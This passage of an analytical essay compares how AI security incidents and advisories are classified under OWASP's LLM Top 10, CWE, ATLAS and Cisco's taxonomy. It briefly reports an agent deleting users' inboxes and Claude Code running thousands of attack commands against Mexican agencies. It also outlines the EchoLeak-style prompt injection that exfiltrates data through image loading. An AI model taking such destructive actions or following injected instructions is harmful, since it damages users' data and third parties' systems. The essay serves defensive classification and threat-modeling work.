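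| The reply contains an image address that carries the data, and the employee's software requests the image | Improper output handling | CWE-116, on failing to encode output properly | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

All three schemes have a category for the case, although the second row is less certain because MITRE cautions that indirect injection may belong outside CWE-1427. But analysts who had to choose one OWASP category could reasonably disagree. Some might pick prompt injection, because the attack started there, and others sensitive information disclosure, because that was the damage.

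If analysts could choose several labels, most would probably include the three in the table but disagree about excessive agency. Copilot could read a lot of private data, but it is designed to search a company's files. Some analysts might also add vector and embedding weaknesses if the attacker had worded the email so that Copilot's search would select it for many questions.

The labels do help with repairs, because each identifies a different thing to fix. For prompt injection, it is the way Copilot treats outsiders' text; for disclosure, the data it may combine with that text; and for output handling, the images it loads. An organisation that recorded only "prompt injection" could overlook the image loading, which was probably the easiest to fix. Recording causes and consequences in separate fields would help, because analysts wouldn't have to choose between them.

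### The breach of Mexican government systems

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of AI. Researchers recovered records of the attack from servers the attacker controlled. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led AI to execute 5,317 commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped the attacker write exploits and map the agencies' networks. The breach affected tax records, patient files and electoral infrastructure, among other things. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* adds that the attacker also used ChatGPT and that the campaign exposed roughly 150 GB of data.

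OWASP included the breach in its round-up for the first quarter of 2026. Claw Times reports that OWASP filed it under excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure on the 2025 LLM list, and under tool misuse on the agentic list. Version 20 of MITRE's ATT&CK has 61 campaigns, which are sets of intrusions over a limited period with common targets and aims. One of them is an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The release note doesn't mention Claude, but it almost certainly refers to the same breach.

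OWASP's labels are hard to defend. Its sensitive information disclosure category covers data that leaks from an application built on an LLM, but this data came from the agencies' own systems. If this case counted, so would any data theft in which the thief had asked a chatbot for help.

Whether an application has excessive agency depends on what its job requires. Here the application was the attacker's copy of Claude Code, and its job was to break into the agencies. The usual remedy, limiting the tool's permissions to what the user needs, would have changed nothing because the attacker needed them to break in. Anthropic could reasonably ask whether its product should run thousands of commands against strangers' computers, but that question is about a user's misuse of a powerful tool.

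Tool misuse seems closer but is still an awkward fit, because an agent that does what its user asks hasn't misused its tools from the user's point of view, and the agencies had no control over those tools. If the attacker had to talk Claude out of a refusal, that step was a jailbreak. OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection, the one obvious label missing from the filing.

The agencies could have suffered the same breach even if they had never used AI, so AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target. ATT&CK therefore fits the case better. Using its techniques, the agencies would examine their own logins, unpatched software and networks, whereas under OWASP's labels they would restrict an assistant they may not have had.

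Including the breach in the round-up was still reasonable. OWASP (2026) presents the series as a selection of major incidents, not a complete list, and in 2025 the series' stated scope was exploits "involving or targeting Generative AI". The second-quarter edition that year (OWASP, 2025) also included a deepfake voice scam aimed at banking systems. OWASP could keep such cases and label them "AI used by the attacker" instead of assigning them a category for flaws in LLM applications.

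Several of the other cases in the early 2026 round-up fit their categories much better. An OpenClaw agent deleted the contents of users' inboxes, which is excessive agency, and GrafanaGhost was a way to extract data through indirect prompt injection. But the round-up covered only eight incidents, so misclassifying one affects an eighth of the record.

The first quarterly round-up of 2026 used OWASP's 2025 list, and OWASP switched to the 2026 list for the third quarter, so anyone adding up the round-ups has to check which list each edition's category numbers refer to.

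### One hundred security advisories

Two incidents can show how a filing goes wrong but not how often. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, provide better evidence on that. They studied GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source software, in four steps:

1. They searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295.
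2. They checked the 133 software packages involved. They set aside 35 advisories about packages whose main purpose had nothing to do with LLMs, which left 260.
3. They drew a random sample of 100 from those.
4. Two annotators independently gave each of the 100 one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, or "miscellaneous" if none fitted. They then settled their differences by discussion.

| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories out of 100 |
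|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The two empty categories don't show that these problems are rare, because GitHub's advisories concern software packages that developers can repair. A company whose chatbot misstates a refund policy or reveals its instructions has no package to report. Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident records, so how often it appears depends heavily on the source.

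The source of the data also affects supply chain's lead over the other categories. A flaw in one of these packages is a supply chain problem for developers who build on it, but the people who maintain the package would class it as a mistake in their own code. A furniture shop that used the packages could call all 100 advisories supply chain problems. Annotators need to agree on whose point of view they are taking before they can agree on this category.

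Unless the counts contain an error, at least eight advisories fitted none of the ten categories. The counts add up to 136 labels. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and at least seven of those had three, so these 37 account for at least 81 labels. That leaves at most 55 labels for the other 63 advisories, which had no more than one each.

### How well did the annotators agree?

Before their discussion, the annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

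κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first measure of agreement equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Shifat and colleagues also report 0.95 on a second measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives higher values than the first when one answer is much more common than the other.

A rough reconstruction shows what these figures could mean in practice. Suppose each annotator answers yes or no for ten categories on 100 advisories, and says yes in 136 of the 1,000 decisions. By chance they would agree on 0.136² + 0.864², or about 76.5%, of the decisions, mostly by both saying no. If they actually agree on 94.4%, kappa is

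(0.944 − 0.765) / (1 − 0.765) ≈ 0.76,

and AC1 is 0.93, close to the published figure. In this example, the annotators choose the same label 108 times, and only one of them chooses it another 56 times. They share about two-thirds of the labels that either of them proposes.

That level of agreement is good for categories that overlap this much, but it still allows considerable disagreement about individual cases. The annotators had also written a detailed guide to applying the categories, so two strangers with only OWASP's text would probably agree less often.

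The study found that the underlying flaws had changed much less. The 100 advisories contained 55 types of CWE weakness, and the most common were old problems such as command injection and the unsafe loading of data. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding flaw specific to LLMs, but the way an attacker reached the flaw was different. In seven advisories, prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency occurred together. In one of these, an attacker's prompt influenced the values that a model passed to a tool, and the software sent them on unchecked to be run as commands.

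The CWE and OWASP schemes work best together. GitHub's records have no field that shows whether a model was involved, so that information is lost if an advisory has only a CWE number. But a programmer couldn't tell from an OWASP label alone which line to repair.

The study also lists the 13 pairs of OWASP category and CWE weakness that occurred at least four times, and only two of them appear in the crosswalk by Singh and colleagues. For excessive agency, the crosswalk gives missing authorisation and missing authentication, but command injection was the most common weakness in the advisories. This difference doesn't make the crosswalk wrong, because the crosswalk matches each risk to the weakness that resembles it most, and an advisory with several labels can pair a category with an almost unrelated flaw. But a team that searched its code only for the weaknesses in the crosswalk would miss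 many of the flaws that developers report.

### Threats that three methods missed

Developers can also use the list before anything has gone wrong, to check whether their threat model has gaps. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, did this with three published methods. They narrowed 337 studies down to eight and chose three methods that deal with generative AI:

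- The AI-as-a-Service framework builds on STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats, such as tampering and denial of service.
- ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and on OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate guide.

The researchers applied all three methods to a real system at a small company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses LLMs to write market reports, so, like the shop's assistant, it processes text from outsiders. The researchers then matched the threats they found with each method to OWASP's 2025 categories.

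| OWASP 2025 category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
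| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

All three methods missed supply chain and excessive agency, the two most common categories in the advisory study. The company had suppliers to consider, since it bought its models and automation software from Microsoft. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods had symbols or threat lists for things like third-party libraries. An analyst who draws only processes and the data flowing between them can easily overlook where the processes came from.

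ThreatFinderAI uses ATLAS, which covers attacks on the AI supply chain, but it produced no threats in that category. Combining a method with a good catalogue therefore doesn't guarantee that analysts will see the relevant entries.

The study covers one system, and the researchers did the matching themselves. They left a cell empty when the match was unclear, which may have made the methods look worse. They also used the OWASP list as the standard, so they couldn't detect a threat that OWASP had also left out. Still, comparing the methods against just ten headings exposed five gaps, which is a good result.

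Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and gave ThreatFinderAI the highest ratings. They hadn't used the methods themselves, so the ratings are first impressions. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". When asked what would make them adopt a method, participants said they wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing task-tracking system.

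### Testing a model without its application

*Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) applies the list to models alone. Shahin and Alsmadi wrote 100 hostile prompts, ten for each 2025 category, and gave them to ten of Meta's Llama models. Five were Llama Guard models, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers asked every model whether each prompt was safe, and counted a success if the word "unsafe" appeared in the first ten tokens of the answer.

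Llama-Guard-3-1B scored highest, at 76%. The larger Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 33%, and two general-purpose models with 8 billion parameters scored zero. The researchers conclude that specialised training matters more than size.

The scores are weak evidence about security. A model that answered "unsafe" to everything would catch every hostile prompt, and the study doesn't report how often the models flagged harmless ones. The small models may therefore be better at telling hostile prompts from harmless ones, or they may just answer "unsafe" more often. The two models that scored zero weren't trained to follow instructions, so they may not have answered the question at all, and the researchers counted any such reply as "safe".

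A more basic problem is that the test measured whether models recognise attacks, not whether they resist them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised all ten prompt injections and none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt. Shahin and Alsmadi therefore call it highly resilient to prompt injection and almost entirely vulnerable to system prompt extraction, but the test prompts gave it no tools to misuse and no secret instructions to reveal. Ten prompts are also few for measuring recognition, since a model that misses a quarter of all injections would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

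OWASP defines its risks for whole applications, and a test of the model can cover only part of each one.

| Category | What a test of the model can measure | What depends on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How often the model follows a hostile instruction | Whose text reaches the model, and what it can do afterwards |
| Misinformation | How often the model makes false statements | Whether it receives current facts, and who acts on its answers |
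| Hidden context exposure | How readily the model repeats a trial system prompt | Whether the real one contains anything valuable |
| Excessive agency | Whether the model tends to ask for harmful actions | Which tools and permissions it has |
| Improper output handling | How often the model writes a script when an attacker asks for one | Whether the browser runs it |
| Supply chain | Whether the model reacts to a known trigger | Where the model and the software around it came from |

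A benchmark of the model would give the furniture shop's assistant the same score whether the refund tool's code enforces the £100 limit or the limit appears only in the system prompt. The benchmark can help the shop choose between models, but a supplier that advertises a model as "tested against the OWASP Top 10" has tested only the middle column.

### Cisco's longer list

In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, argue that OWASP's list is too narrow because it covers little of an AI system's life cycle and little harmful content. They also say that the list lacks detail about how attacks work and that teams find it hard to turn into controls. However, they praise OWASP for turning scattered research into accessible categories that teams can test.

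Cisco's taxonomy has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It includes 25 types of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice, because an attacker may use a technical trick to make a model produce such content. Separate lists cover 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and 22 threats to the supply chain.

The additional categories improve coverage. The Mexican breach does not fit well anywhere on OWASP's LLM list, but Cisco has an objective called "System Misuse / Malicious Application", which describes what the attacker did with Claude. EchoLeak fits Cisco's entries for indirect prompt injection, data exfiltration and insecure output handling, much as it fits OWASP's.

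More categories also create more opportunities to disagree. In the main text of Cisco's report, for example, AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection, but in the appendix it is goal manipulation. OB-002 is data theft in one place and jailbreaking in the other. Two analysts who used different pages would give the same attack different codes. Cisco maintains a current version online, which should take precedence.

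Cisco also compares the frameworks in a table with seven criteria. It gives itself a "yes" on all of them, which is unsurprising because it chose the criteria to match its own design. OWASP gets a single "yes", for AI security. Its "no" for handling several types of media is out of date, since OWASP's 2026 edition covers instructions in images and audio. As for controls, Cisco's report acknowledges that the first release of its own framework doesn't comprehensively match objectives to them either.

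The best reply to Cisco is that a short list helps a team decide where to start, which a list that includes everything doesn't do. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson speaks of using evidence to sharpen how the project prioritises risk. A team can discuss ten categories in one meeting, but not 112 subtechniques. The furniture shop could use the Top 10 to see that prompt injection and excessive agency deserve its attention, then turn to Cisco's subtechniques or ATLAS for ideas about what to test.

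This reply addresses the complaints about length and detail, but not the problem of overlap. OWASP could keep the list at ten entries and still add a rule for choosing between supply chain and poisoning when a downloaded model contains a hidden trigger. It could also publish a set of correctly labeled cases, so that people filing incidents at different companies can follow the same examples.
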